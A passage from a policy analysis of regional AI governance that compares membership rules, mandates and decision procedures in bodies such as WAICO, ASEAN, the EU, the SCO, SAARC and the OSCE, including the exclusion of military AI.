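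At least five of ASEAN's eleven members have also signed: Brunei, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Vietnam. If WAICO does produce technical standards, these governments could bring them into ASEAN's discussions, although ASEAN's other members would have had no part in writing them. ASEAN could also influence WAICO, since five governments with a common position would have some influence among WAICO's 38.

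Open admission gives members little reason to trust each other. Brazil cannot infer Iran's intentions from the fact that both accepted the same invitation. Such a body will probably find it easiest to work on training and common standards, where members reveal few secrets. Cao and Sun report that China's spokesman promised to focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. This work can raise a different concern about dependence on the host. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India told Outlook Business that indebted countries risk "algorithmic lock-in", and urged members to press for real technology transfer and control over their own data.

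### Do admission rules predict what a body stands for?

Guey and colleagues tried to place WAICO among existing arrangements in June 2026, a month before the signing. They recorded who could join each of the fifteen AI instruments and institutions they had scored on machinery and values. The table groups their scores by admission rule. Negative orientation scores indicate a leaning towards rights and safety, and positive scores indicate a leaning towards sovereignty and development.

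| Admission rule | Cases | Orientation | Average machinery score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | 4 | −1.5 to −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Technical capability | 1 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Geography | 3 | −2.0 to +1.5 | 3.0 |
| Open to any state | 4 | 0 to +2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Club" | 3 | −1.0 to +2.0 | 1.7 |

All four bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while none of the open bodies does. WAICO's proposed design scored +2.0, tying with a statement by the BRICS countries at the top of the scale. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership and no values test with an agenda centred on development. Apart from WAICO's proposed design, the only case with that combination is a declaration that China issued in 2023.

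The geography row, the most useful one for regional bodies, covers nearly the full width of the scale, from the EU's AI Act at one end to the African Union's strategy near the other. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what a body's members want from AI governance from the fact that they are neighbours, although three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The low machinery score for open bodies is somewhat misleading because two of the four cases, the Chinese declaration and WAICO as it stood before anyone had signed, got one point each. The UN's new AI bodies and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics are also open to all states, and they got three points each, as many as the G7's Hiroshima process. The score also does not measure how deep the commitments go. The OECD's AI principles scored four, although they are voluntary.

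There are other reasons to treat the paper's results with caution. The method section defines four admission rules, but the results use a fifth, "club", for the BRICS statement and two AI summits. The African Union, ASEAN and the EU get the same score for breadth of membership, although the African Union has five times as many members as ASEAN. WAICO's scores come from China's own account of its aims, whereas several of the comparison cases are negotiated legal texts, and negotiators usually have to scale back their aims. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this last problem.

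They also left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership that works to close the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency, not a general rule-making body for AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the gap WAICO is supposed to fill rather narrow.

Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth is in Brazil, which went on to sign the agreement. Their affiliations are another reason for researchers elsewhere to repeat the scoring, though they don't make the scores wrong. The paper predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, which has been true so far, and that it would share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which looks about right, since Brazil and Serbia belong to both. It also predicted that WAICO would impose no political condition on entry, but checking this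 would require the agreement's rules on admission.

### Observers, partners and companies

Outsiders can take part in a body's work without becoming full members. Observers normally attend and speak but do not vote. Companies, campaign groups and academics had this status when governments drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to JURIST. ASEAN has "dialogue partners", including the United States, China and India, which meet its ministers regularly and pay for joint programmes.

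Outside partners give a region access to skills and compute that its own members lack, but disputes between those partners can also disrupt the region's work. If China pays for the training programme and the United States pays for the testing centre, a dispute between the two could stop work that no member in the region objected to.

The Council of Europe's convention gives non-members a stronger position than observers have. A non-member that ratifies it takes part in the conference of the parties and helps pay for the meetings, at a rate it negotiates with the Committee of Ministers. It has no seat on the Committee, which approves amendments, but an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it. The United States, for example, could block any amendment if it ratified the convention. Requiring unanimous acceptance protects non-members from new duties they have not accepted,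 but it also makes the text very hard to update, which is a serious drawback for a treaty about AI.

Companies often know more about advanced AI than the governments that want to regulate it. In a region without a frontier developer, officials may have no other source for details of how a model behaves. Observer status lets a company explain its systems without voting on the rules that will bind it. But a body cannot normally compel an observer to disclose anything, and members may suspect that a foreign company will pass on what it hears to its home government. It would make sense to invite companies to technical sessions and exclude them when members discuss enforcement or national weaknesses.

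### Including rivals or starting with the willing

The best argument for including rivals from the start is that much of the danger comes from them. If South Asian governments set up a system to warn each other about AI-assisted cyberattacks without India or Pakistan, it would miss the incidents most likely to end in a military crisis. Excluded states can also build their own organisation. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example, built by governments that had felt like guests in Western-led bodies. Once two competing organisations exist, merging them is difficult because each has staff and sponsors with an interest in keeping it going.

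Supporters of starting with only the willing governments can reply that a rival at the founding conference may delay the text or weaken it until it binds nobody. A smaller group can begin work sooner and show that the arrangement is useful. Taiwan News supports this by contrasting Japan and Taiwan, which have deepened their cooperation on semiconductor investment without diplomatic relations, with the more ambitious Chip 4, which has achieved little. The comparison is weak evidence at best, since two partners nearly always agree more easily than four. Chip 4 was also a group of friendly governments, so leaving out the obvious rival does not guarantee that the rest will cooperate.

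Starting with few members can also make it harder to add others later. If admitting a new member requires everyone's consent, each founder can veto its rivals. In a South Asian body founded with Pakistan but without India, Pakistan could later block India from joining. Founders can avoid this by naming in the founding agreement the states that may join at any time, or by letting a qualified majority admit new members.

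The Council of Europe lets non-members that helped write its AI convention join later without an invitation, even if they did not sign at first. A regional body could do the same by inviting a rival to help draft its agreement and letting it join later if it chose not to sign. The rival might, however, weaken the text during drafting and then never join.

Whether a body should admit every country in the region or only a few probably depends on its task. A hotline for AI incidents is of little use unless rivals join it, and they can use it without telling each other much. A group that shares details of unpatched security flaws needs far more trust, and would do better to start with a few willing members. The same region could have both a hotline open to every country and a smaller group that shares details of flaws.

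## What the body may do, and the exclusion of military AI

The tasks that governments give a regional body determine how far its members have to trust one another. A course for civil servants requires little trust, but an inspection lets foreign experts see inside a member's computing centres. Natorski cites a survey by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who sorted 47 proposals for global AI institutions into seven functions, including norm-setting, joint research and enforcement. The table lists a comparable range of functions for a regional body, roughly in order of how much members must give up. The last column is a judgement based on what rivals usually fear: cheating, a neighbour's gains and the exposure of secrets.

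| Task | What members give up | Staff and money | Legal power needed | Rivals who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and exchange | Officials' time | A few organisers, often paid by a donor | None | Almost any |
| Common guidance | Very little | A drafting group | None | Almost any, if the wording is loose |
| Technical standards | Some control over product design | Engineers, for several years | None, unless a law makes the standard compulsory | Most, unless each backs its own companies |
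| Pooled compute | Money and a share of machine time | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars, plus operators | An agreement on ownership and access | Those with little fear of military use |
| Joint model testing | Knowledge of models and their weaknesses | Skilled testers and secure computers | Access agreements with developers | Rivals testing a third party's model |
| Binding rules | Freedom to legislate differently | Lawyers and regulators | A treaty or law-making power | Those that trust the courts or need the market |
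| Inspection | Secrecy | Permanent inspectors | A right of entry | Those that fear cheating more than exposure |

The body's possible functions rank differently by cost than by how much they restrict members. Drafting a treaty costs far less than a large supercomputer but restricts members more. How much a function restricts a member also depends on the country. A state with no large computing centres gives up almost nothing by agreeing to inspections of them, so its consent is little evidence that its better-equipped neighbours would agree.

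### Training and guidance

A regional body can start training people with a small staff and outside funding, and rivals can send people to the same course without telling each other anything sensitive. In Southeast Asia's six largest economies, 85% of organisations have trouble finding AI staff, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment*. The ASEAN Foundation runs a literacy programme called AI Ready ASEAN with $5 million from Google's charitable arm. At their May summit in Cebu, the leaders of ASEAN (2026) credited the programme with progress on policy dialogue and on research into how ready schools are for AI.

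Even the United States and China can agree on this kind of work. Both endorsed an APEC initiative on AI for 2026 to 2030 at the Gyeongju summit in South Korea in late 2025. The initiative promotes innovation, skills and investment in infrastructure, and is entirely voluntary. South Korea offered to set up an Asia-Pacific AI centre to support it. APEC otherwise works mainly through workshops and studies that individual members propose, so how much of the initiative is carried out will depend on which members volunteer.

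ASEAN has produced more guidance than most regional bodies. *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* (Kao, 2026) lists a guide on AI governance and ethics from 2024, followed in 2025 by an expanded guide on generative AI and a "responsible AI roadmap" for governments. The 2024 guide advises companies on matters such as who in the firm is responsible for an AI system and how closely a person should supervise it. Its structure closely follows a framework that Singapore first published in 2019, which suggests that a member with expertise can shape a voluntary text without formal power over the others.

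In January 2026, ASEAN's digital ministers also agreed in the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) to harmonise policy under a working group on AI governance, share good practice and set up supervised trials of new systems. Members can still make their own laws, and Vietnam's AI law, the region's first comprehensive one, took effect on 1 March 2026. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, reports that an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium two days before the law took effect. The law already gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. A bank that operates in both Vietnam and Laos will therefore have legal duties in Vietnam but, at regional level, only advice to follow in Laos.

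The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, is mainly a plan for governments. From 2025 to 2030, members are supposed to write national strategies, train staff, build up data and computing infrastructure, and set up oversight of AI, with an emphasis on uses such as agriculture, health and education. The strategy came without a dedicated fund, so most of the money has to come from national budgets and foreign partners. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments declared that they would create an Africa AI Fund, with a target of raising $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. That target is roughly a hundred times the African Union's annual budget. National strategies are the most likely part to go ahead, because a government can write one cheaply and on its own.

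### A proposal to review what members do

Voluntary guidance gives a region no regular way to find out who follows it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a proposal for ASEAN to begin with a regional review mechanism to check whether members apply the guidance consistently. Each member would also set up a national AI office, and those with less capacity would get money and technical help. According to the proposal, members may drift towards EU, American or Chinese models without any follow-up, although ASEAN's flexible approach lets countries at very different stages take part. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, for example, are still in the early stages of developing and using AI.

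A review could compile members' own reports. ASEAN does something similar for economic integration, and its leaders reported in May 2026 that members had completed 87.4% of the measures in their economic blueprint for 2025. Such a figure reflects how many planned measures officials have marked as complete, so a government could score well on AI by translating the guide and holding a seminar. Outside reviewers could learn more by talking to companies and their customers.

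Southeast Asian governments already accept outside review of their economies. Economists from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office visit its members, which include China and Japan, and publish assessments. Members cooperate partly because the office supports a currency-swap arrangement that they may need in a financial crisis. An AI review could offer a similar incentive by giving extra training money or computer time to members that take part. Rivals might still object if reviewers asked about policing or cybersecurity, so the first reviews would probably have to stick to consumer uses of AI.

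The Tech for Good Institute proposes linking the national AI offices of ASEAN's six largest economies through regular meetings, joint assessments and "mutual recognition", under which Thailand, for example, would accept Indonesia's assessment of an AI product instead of repeating it. Companies would save money, but a careless assessment in one country could expose people in all six to an unsafe product, so each government would need a way to check the others' work. The brief covers only six of ASEAN's eleven members, which makes agreement easier but leaves out the countries that need the most help.

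### Technical standards

A standard turns a general principle into requirements an engineer can check, such as which tests to run on a system and how to record the results. Much of the work of writing standards needs no treaty, but it takes experts years, and a large company can afford to send more of them than a small country can. The EU depends on standards to make its AI Act workable, because the law presumes that a company following the official standards complies with the matching parts of the Act. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one reason EU legislators later postponed some of the Act's duties.

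Rivals also find it harder to share standards that affect who can trade with whom. APEC developed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme that certifies how companies handle personal data. In 2022 seven participants, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan, launched a separate version outside APEC. The move opened the scheme to countries beyond the Pacific and left China and Russia, which belong to APEC, without a say in its future.

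### Pooled compute and joint testing

ASEAN has begun to share hardware. In May 2026 its leaders welcomed the group's first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to all members and delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. For scale, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At full speed, the ASEAN facility would need

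10²⁵ / (4.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁹ seconds,

which is about 75 years. The leaders gave no numerical precision for their figure, and this matters a good deal. Supercomputer operators often quote speeds for 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train models with less precise arithmetic that common AI chips do about fifteen times faster. On that reading the job would take about five years. Either way, the machine is suited to research and to adapting existing models for local languages, not to training a frontier model.

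The machine's small size probably makes it easier to share. Cambodia would gain little military advantage from a few weeks on it, so Thailand has little reason to object. Governments would worry more about a larger machine. The EU already has much larger ones. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that the EU helped pay for, cost about €500 million and has around 24,000 AI chips. The Philippines has proposed an ASEAN hub that would give small firms AI tools, training and advice, along with "industrial scale" computing. The leaders welcomed this proposal in May, but it had not yet been carried out. If ASEAN builds such a hub, its members will have to agree on who gets priority and whether a university with a defence contract may use it.

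A body that runs joint model tests needs skilled staff and access to the models, which is more awkward to arrange. Rivals may find it easiest to test a model that none of them made. In late 2024 Singapore ran an exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries, including China, India and Japan, looked for cultural bias in four language models. Doing so revealed little about their own countries' systems. Testing whether a model can help break into a power grid would be riskier, because an attacker could use the results.

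ASEAN's AI safety network, AI Safe, could eventually organise such tests. ASEAN (2025) announced it in a leaders' declaration that October, and Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes it as voluntary. Its functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left ministers to work out how it would operate and who would fund it over the long term.

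Since then, progress has mainly been organisational. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. Malaysia expects foreign governments, companies and universities to help with training and research, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. A document from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes cooperation on a capacity-building partnership programme for the network. But in July, nearly nine months after the declaration, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish the network within the year. Without a legal right of access, the network's staff would have to test models that anyone can download or rely on developers' goodwill.

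### Binding rules

ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation. It is the group's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy, and it covers data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

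DEFA's part on AI seems much softer than the word "binding" suggests. In ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), ministers listed AI among "emerging topics" on which members would set up mechanisms for regulatory cooperation, and in May 2026 ASEAN's leaders still described the subject as "cooperation". A duty to cooperate is hard to break, since a government can probably meet it by sending officials to the meetings. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that the first projects could be digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. None of these is an AI project, although easier data flows would help companies that develop AI.

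The agreement lets members that are ready go ahead with a project while others join later. Gan gave the example of a few countries opening data flows in one sector, subject to safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. This flexibility helps rivals as well as poorer members, because a government can accept the agreement but stay out of a project that would send sensitive data to a neighbour. It may also leave the region with small, separate groups of cooperating members. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027, wants to use the year to promote shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026).

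The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014, took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. An AI convention that took as long would take effect long after the systems its drafters had in mind were obsolete.

The EU's AI Act imposes far heavier duties than any of these. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them and report serious incidents. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that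 screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Enforcing the EU's AI Act takes staff as well as legal power. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and national regulators enforce much of the law. EU members accept the arrangement because they already share a market and a court, and don't expect one another to use the rules as cover for spying. India and Pakistan don't have that kind of shared market or confidence in each other, so if they copied the Act, they would lack the conditions that make it work.

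The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some cases, access to a model to evaluate it. This is the closest any regional body has come to inspecting AI, but it applies only to companies. No regional body can inspect its member governments' AI programmes, least of all those of their armed forces.

### How civilian mandates leave out the military

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes "matters relating to national defence". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but they must still carry out those activities in line with international law, including human rights law.

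These exclusions predate the current concern about AI. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts defence outside its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Drafters of an AI text could therefore adopt a familiar boundary without debating it again. It is hard to say how much governments would have resisted a wider text, because the drafters had little legal room to offer one.

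ASEAN's guide is for organisations that use AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This could mean that the guide covers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military purposes, or that it excludes them along with military ones. The ambiguity hardly matters in a voluntary guide, but in a treaty it would let each government choose the reading it preferred.

The EU's wording is more precise. Suppose a drone company sells software that recognises objects in aerial photographs. If it sells the software to farmers, the Act applies, though the duties may be light. If an army buys the same product and uses it only to find targets, that use falls outside the Act. A version that the company makes solely for the army is also outside the Act, but if the army lends it to the police to watch a football crowd, the Act applies to that use. A company that markets one product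 for both civilian and military purposes must still comply with the Act.

This rule is workable for a court, but it depends on someone knowing how people use the system, and a civilian regulator has no right to check that on a military base. General-purpose models make the boundary even harder to see. A language model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and its developer may not know during training how customers will use it. Similarly, an engineer who learns to adapt models on an ASEAN course can later take a job at a defence ministry. A civilian mandate therefore limits what a body regulates, but it can't stop members from gaining military skills through the body's work.

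The EU does set one rule for military AI through its spending. The European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. A member can still develop such a weapon with its own money, but the rule shows that a regional body can influence military research without inspections if it offers enough funding to attract members.

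### What regional groups have agreed on military AI

Several groups of neighbouring countries have discussed the subject in separate meetings. In February 2023, governments from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Belén, Costa Rica, to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In their communiqué, they agreed to promote the urgent negotiation of a binding international treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration supporting a treaty that September, and West African governments made a similar call in Freetown in 2024.

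These texts commit governments to work for a worldwide treaty. They don't ban autonomous weapons within the region or provide for inspections. Most of these governments make no such weapons, and Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, so they give up little by supporting a ban. They gain some influence by speaking together in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Natorski notes that scholars have described how hard it is to reach agreement in those talks.

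ASEAN's defence ministers took a milder approach. Meeting in Penang in February 2025, they adopted a joint statement on AI in the defence sector and agreed to promote responsible use, exchange knowledge and build up expertise. They did not call for a ban or agree to limit any weapon. This is again training and guidance, but among defence officials. There is little sign that military AI has become a priority for the region's leaders. In their May 2026 statement, the paragraph on the defence ministers' work covers new areas of practical cooperation and seven expert working groups but does not mention AI.

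The third strand is part of a worldwide process. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Before the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, organisers held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and another online for Europe and North America. Officials could explain their concerns there without committing their governments to anything. The discussions contributed to the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding text that about 60 countries endorsed and that includes support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

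China did not endorse the blueprint. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Regional consultations may have helped smaller states be heard, but they could not make the leading military powers sign.

### Whether to keep the mandate civilian

Supporters of a civilian mandate can cite Thailand and Cambodia, though the case shows only that rivals can agree on something that requires almost nothing of them. The two fought in July 2025, and in October both joined the declaration on ASEAN's AI safety network. Fighting broke out again in December, yet ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the Hanoi declaration in January. If the network had been responsible for checking military drones, either government could have found a reason to block it. But ASEAN has not yet asked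 the two for anything that either would find hard to give while they are fighting.

The argument against excluding military AI is that rival neighbours have most to fear from each other's armed forces, and a body that may not discuss them can do little to reduce that fear. The body may even increase it, because when two rivals pool researchers and chips for civilian purposes, each can suspect the other of passing what it learns to its army, and a strictly civilian secretariat has no authority to investigate. The exclusion also gives governments a reason to label a project "national security" when they would rather not apply the rules to it, as they might with border surveillance.

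Part of the disagreement is about where the main danger lies. A civilian mandate covers most of the danger from commercial models that help criminals attack hospitals or banks, because the body can set conditions for the companies that supply the models. It does not cover an air force that lets software choose targets during a border crisis. Southeast Asia's leaders have publicly worried far more about online scams than about autonomous weapons. In South Asia, which has two nuclear-armed rivals, the military danger seems much more serious.

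A region could go further and ban a type of weapon outright. Southeast Asian states banned nuclear weapons from their region by treaty in 1995, although no member had any to give up. In May 2026 their leaders were still asking the nuclear powers to sign the treaty's protocol without reservations. A similar ban on some kinds of autonomous weapon would bind the members and might discourage a local arms race, but outside powers could ignore it. It would also be harder to verify than a nuclear ban, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

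The civilian limit makes sense for training, consumer guidance and a small shared computer, where including defence would achieve little and give every member with a military secret a reason to object. It makes less sense for testing advanced models, because some of the results have military value even under a civilian mandate. Founders should decide in advance who may see those results and which defence officials to consult. ASEAN could do this without a new treaty, since its digital and defence ministers already meet separately and could appoint a small joint group. For laws on companies, the EU's treatment of mixed-use products is worth copying because it keeps a product under civilian rules even when one of the buyers is an army.

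## How decisions are taken and how one member can stop them

After the founders have settled a body's membership and powers, a member government can still try to stop a project by keeping it off the agenda, objecting to the text, withholding money or blocking the appointment of the person who would run it. The decision rule determines how many of these methods a single government can use. Suppose one member of a ten-state body proposes a shared centre for testing AI models, and a rival member wants to prevent it.

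| Rule | What adoption takes | Where one hostile member can stop the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects | Agenda, text, budget and choice of director |
| Qualified majority | More than half of the votes, often counted by population too | Nowhere alone, unless a related step, such as long-term funding, needs unanimity |
| Weighted voting | Enough votes, shared out by money, population or use | At every vote if its own share is large enough, otherwise nowhere |
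| Opt-out | The usual vote, with a right to stay out | It can only exempt itself |
| Smaller group | Agreement among those taking part | At the start, if using the body's name, staff or money needs everyone's consent |

### A proposal's path under consensus

In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a proposal like this would usually start with ministries. Digital ministers discussed AI in Bishkek on 27 April 2026, four months before the leaders met there, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2026). Each member's national coordinator then helps prepare the summit. Under the SCO's *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, a decision passes at any of these levels if no member objects while the body is considering it. Any member can therefore stop a text by objecting at whichever level it prefers, or let it through despite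 doubts by staying silent.

A new permanent body is harder to create, because the leaders must add a protocol to the Charter, which members must then ratify. BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they signed a protocol that makes two security centres permanent, adds a category of "SCO Partner" and gives English official status. IPD, which runs a Pakistani reference database on the SCO, calls the protocol the Charter's first amendment in 24 years and expects it to need ratification by all ten members. A government that did not want to object in public could sign such a protocol and then delay ratification at home.

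Prime ministers approve the SCO's budget, also by consensus. The Charter reduces some of the conflict over appointments by rotating the post of secretary-general among members in Russian alphabetical order, for a single three-year term. The leaders must still appoint the person, but they don't have to argue over which country is next. Two members can request an emergency meeting of foreign ministers, but every other member must agree to hold it. If India found a second government to support a meeting about a clash with Pakistan, Pakistan could still block it. All the other members must agree to suspend a member, so one loyal ally can prevent a suspension.

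Consensus gets harder as a body grows. If each member had a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the rest, the probability that a body with n members adopts it would be 0.95ⁿ, or about 74% for the six states that founded the SCO, 60% for today's ten, and 5% for a body of 57. Objections aren't independent, though, since a member may object because a rival is in favour. IPD makes a similar point about the SCO's enlargement in 2017, which brought the dispute between India and Pakistan into an organisation where either can block the other.

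### The AI statement without India

SCO leaders issued two texts on AI at their summit in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. All ten members adopted the Tianjin Declaration, in which they affirmed every country's equal right to develop and use AI, promised to guard jointly against its risks, and supported a cooperation roadmap dated June 2025. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate* (2025) reported India's part in these commitments.

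The second text is a separate statement on AI that opens by listing the states whose leaders are making it. The official Russian version lists Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, China, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The list omits India, although the title attributes the statement to the Council of Heads of State.

According to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the nine leaders welcomed several initiatives by name, including a Chinese plan for building AI capacity and the AI Journey conference in Russia. They also pledged to coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and to use the SCO's association of banks to support AI investment. In the Tianjin Declaration, the ten leaders only took note of proposals for an SCO mechanism on AI. Neither text gives a reason for India's absence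 from the list of nine, and the content does not readily explain it, because India accepted the roadmap and much of the same language about safety.

The SCO Charter lets some members pursue "particular cooperation projects" without the others, who keep the right to join later. A political statement is not obviously a project, but the SCO now regularly lists only the members that agree. The Chinese text of the 2026 Bishkek Declaration names eight members that support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and India is again not among them. India has long objected that one of the programme's routes crosses territory it claims in Kashmir. At the same summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi repeated that connectivity projects should respect sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to PMIndia (2026).

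India has also blocked a text altogether. In June 2025 it refused to sign a joint statement by SCO defence ministers in Qingdao, and the meeting ended without a communiqué (Rao, 2025, *China Talkies*). An unnamed source told the Associated Press that India's defence minister thought the draft diluted the country's position on terrorism (*India Rejects Signing SCO Statement Seen as Pro-Pak*, AP report in Mint, 2025). The draft did not mention an attack that April that killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir.

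The same month, India did not join an SCO statement on Israel's strikes against Iran, and the other members issued it anyway. By September, India had joined them in condemning the strikes. The Wire's *After June Rebuff India Backs SCO Statement* found no official explanation for the change. The Tianjin Declaration also condemned the Pahalgam attack. Claus Soong of the German think tank Merics, quoted in Asia News Network's *Xi, Putin and Modi huddle in Tianjin as China pitches SCO unity*, thought this gave India enough recognition "to feel respected".

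These episodes suggest that the outcome depends a lot on whether the dissenting government minds the others speaking without it. The AI statement imposed nothing on India, since most of what the nine promised was voluntary. India would probably object more to a shared testing centre that gave Pakistan access to models or data.

### Who signed the AI memorandum in Bishkek

A year later, the Bishkek summit approved 28 documents, according to the SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026). The heads of state signed a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry, according to a list that Kyrgyzstan's state news agency, Kabar, published on the day. A second, shorter list of documents signed by governments or agencies during the summit includes a memorandum on AI between members' governments.

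Kabar does not name the signatories. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026) attributes the memorandum to "member states", also without naming them. IPD, however, reads the Bishkek Declaration as treating the memorandum as still unsigned, because the leaders stressed "the importance of signing" it. That phrase is weak evidence, since the leaders used nearly the same wording about a declaration on nuclear security that they issued the same day.

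India probably signed the AI memorandum. PMIndia counts four memoranda among the texts adopted at the summit, and Kabar's lists contain exactly four: on climate, AI, information, and cooperation with the African Union Commission. If both counts are right, the Indian government's count included the AI memorandum. *बिश्केक में SCO सम्मेलन हुआ संपन्न* (Nancy, 2026) also lists the signing of four memoranda among the results of Modi's visit. But a government can describe a text as a result of a summit without signing it, and the 2025 statement is a reason not to rely on a title that refers to all the members.

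The concept for data centres leaves most of the difficult decisions for later. Neither Kabar nor CADE gives a site, a budget or a rule for sharing machine time, and a member could object to any of these. In Bishkek, Kazakhstan proposed a related network of AI centres linking universities, research institutes and companies. Its prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, raised the idea again at the October meeting of SCO heads of government in Dushanbe, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported.

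China has moved faster by acting on its own. It set up a China-SCO cooperation centre for AI, and the organisation's secretary-general offered to coordinate with it, according to the SCO (2026). In Bishkek, China announced another centre for AI applications and 100 technology projects over three years. No rival can veto a centre that China pays for and runs, but the other members also have no vote on who may use it. Bypassing consensus in this way therefore gives the most influence to whichever state can afford it.

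### Blockages in South Asia, Europe and export control

The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) has eight members and takes decisions unanimously at every level. Its charter also keeps "bilateral and contentious issues" off the agenda. At the November 2014 summit in Kathmandu, Pakistan held up agreements on road and rail traffic, though all eight members signed one on electricity. In September 2016, militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and refused to attend the summit due in Islamabad that November. Other members also pulled out, the summit did not take place, and the leaders held no summit in the next nine years.

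SAARC's staff in Kathmandu, its university in New Delhi and its development fund kept operating. In March 2020, members held a video conference on COVID-19 and India started an emergency fund. Members pursued more ambitious projects outside SAARC. Bangladesh, Bhutan, India and Nepal signed their own road agreement in 2015, although Bhutan later failed to ratify it. In 2017, India launched a communications satellite for the region, a project Pakistan had declined to join. If a South Asian AI body adopted SAARC's rules, its routine work would probably continue, while India's neighbours other than Pakistan would join Indian projects instead.

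The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and works by consensus. It approved no regular budget for any year from 2022 to 2025, and Russia was among the states that withheld agreement. The staff continued to work on monthly payments based on the 2021 budget of about €138 million. Prices in Austria, where the OSCE has its headquarters, rose by roughly a quarter over those years, so the same sum bought about a fifth less. Russia also refused to extend the mandate of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine beyond 31 March 2022.

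Members can also block appointments. In July 2020 the OSCE lost its secretary-general and the heads of its three other main institutions at once, after Azerbaijan and Tajikistan objected to some of them and other states retaliated by withholding support from the rest. The posts stayed vacant until December, and all four fell vacant again for three months in 2024. Russia also prevented Estonia from chairing the organisation that year, and Malta took its place.

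Some of the OSCE's work continued because it didn't need Russia's consent. Donors paid for a new support programme in Ukraine from November 2022. When Russia blocked the OSCE's annual human rights meeting, Poland, then the OSCE's chair, held a conference in Warsaw instead. In March 2022, 45 states used the Moscow Mechanism to send experts to investigate violations in Ukraine. This procedure lets a group of members start an inquiry without everyone's approval. Members agreed to it in 1991, when relations were unusually good.

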